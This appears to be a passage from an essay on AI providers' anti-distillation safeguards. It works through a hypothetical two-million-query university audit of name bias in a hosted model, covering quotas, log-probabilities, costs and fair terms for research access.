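A provider should start with the first row, which stops some thefts with almost no burden on customers. It should add the more burdensome safeguards only for accounts that collect a lot of answers, and set up the review and appeal before it suspends anyone.

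### A university audit with two million queries

Suppose a university team wants to know whether a hosted model treats job applicants differently because of their names. The team has 2,000 applications and 50 names, and it asks the model about each combination 20 times because the answers vary. That makes two million queries, each of which should return "interview" or "reject".

With a quota of 100 queries a day, the audit would take almost 55 years. The team could open 200 accounts and finish in 100 days, but even a careful reviewer might then suspend the team. The provider would see linked accounts sending nearly identical prompts on one subject, and 13 times as many exchanges in total as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

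The team should register the study before it starts. The university can confirm the lead researcher's identity, so the provider doesn't need passports from every student. The provider can then allow 25,000 queries a day on one account for 80 days and mark the account so that any automatic alarm it triggers goes to a named reviewer. It should keep the same model version available throughout, or the team might mistake the effects of an update for bias.

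If the model answers immediately, log-probabilities could cut the study from two million queries to 100,000, because one request can show the probabilities of both "interview" and "reject". At 510 tokens per query and an average price of $5 per million tokens, the bill would fall from about $5,100 to $255. A $1,000 research grant would cover the smaller study but only about a fifth of the larger one. If the model reasons before answering, its decision can change with the reasoning, so the team would still need repeated queries.

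The provider can also limit how much the account would help someone copy the model. A model trained on one-word decisions learns much less than one trained on worked explanations. The team could ask for short answers in most cases and reasons in a random 2 per cent, which would be 40,000 longer answers in the full study. An audit of medical advice would need long answers throughout, so the provider might ask the university to store them on a secure server.

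The agreement should require the provider to mark any answer that a filter changed or another model wrote, so that the team can leave it out. It should also let the team train a small program to sort the answers, because a broad ban on training might otherwise forbid it. A colleague in a blocked region may need separate permission to see the results.

The provider may ask for an early copy to check for security flaws, but it shouldn't be able to veto publication. If it rejects a proposed study, it should give a reason within a fixed time, such as 20 working days, and let someone outside the company review the decision. Otherwise it could refuse an audit to avoid an embarrassing result and claim to be preventing distillation.
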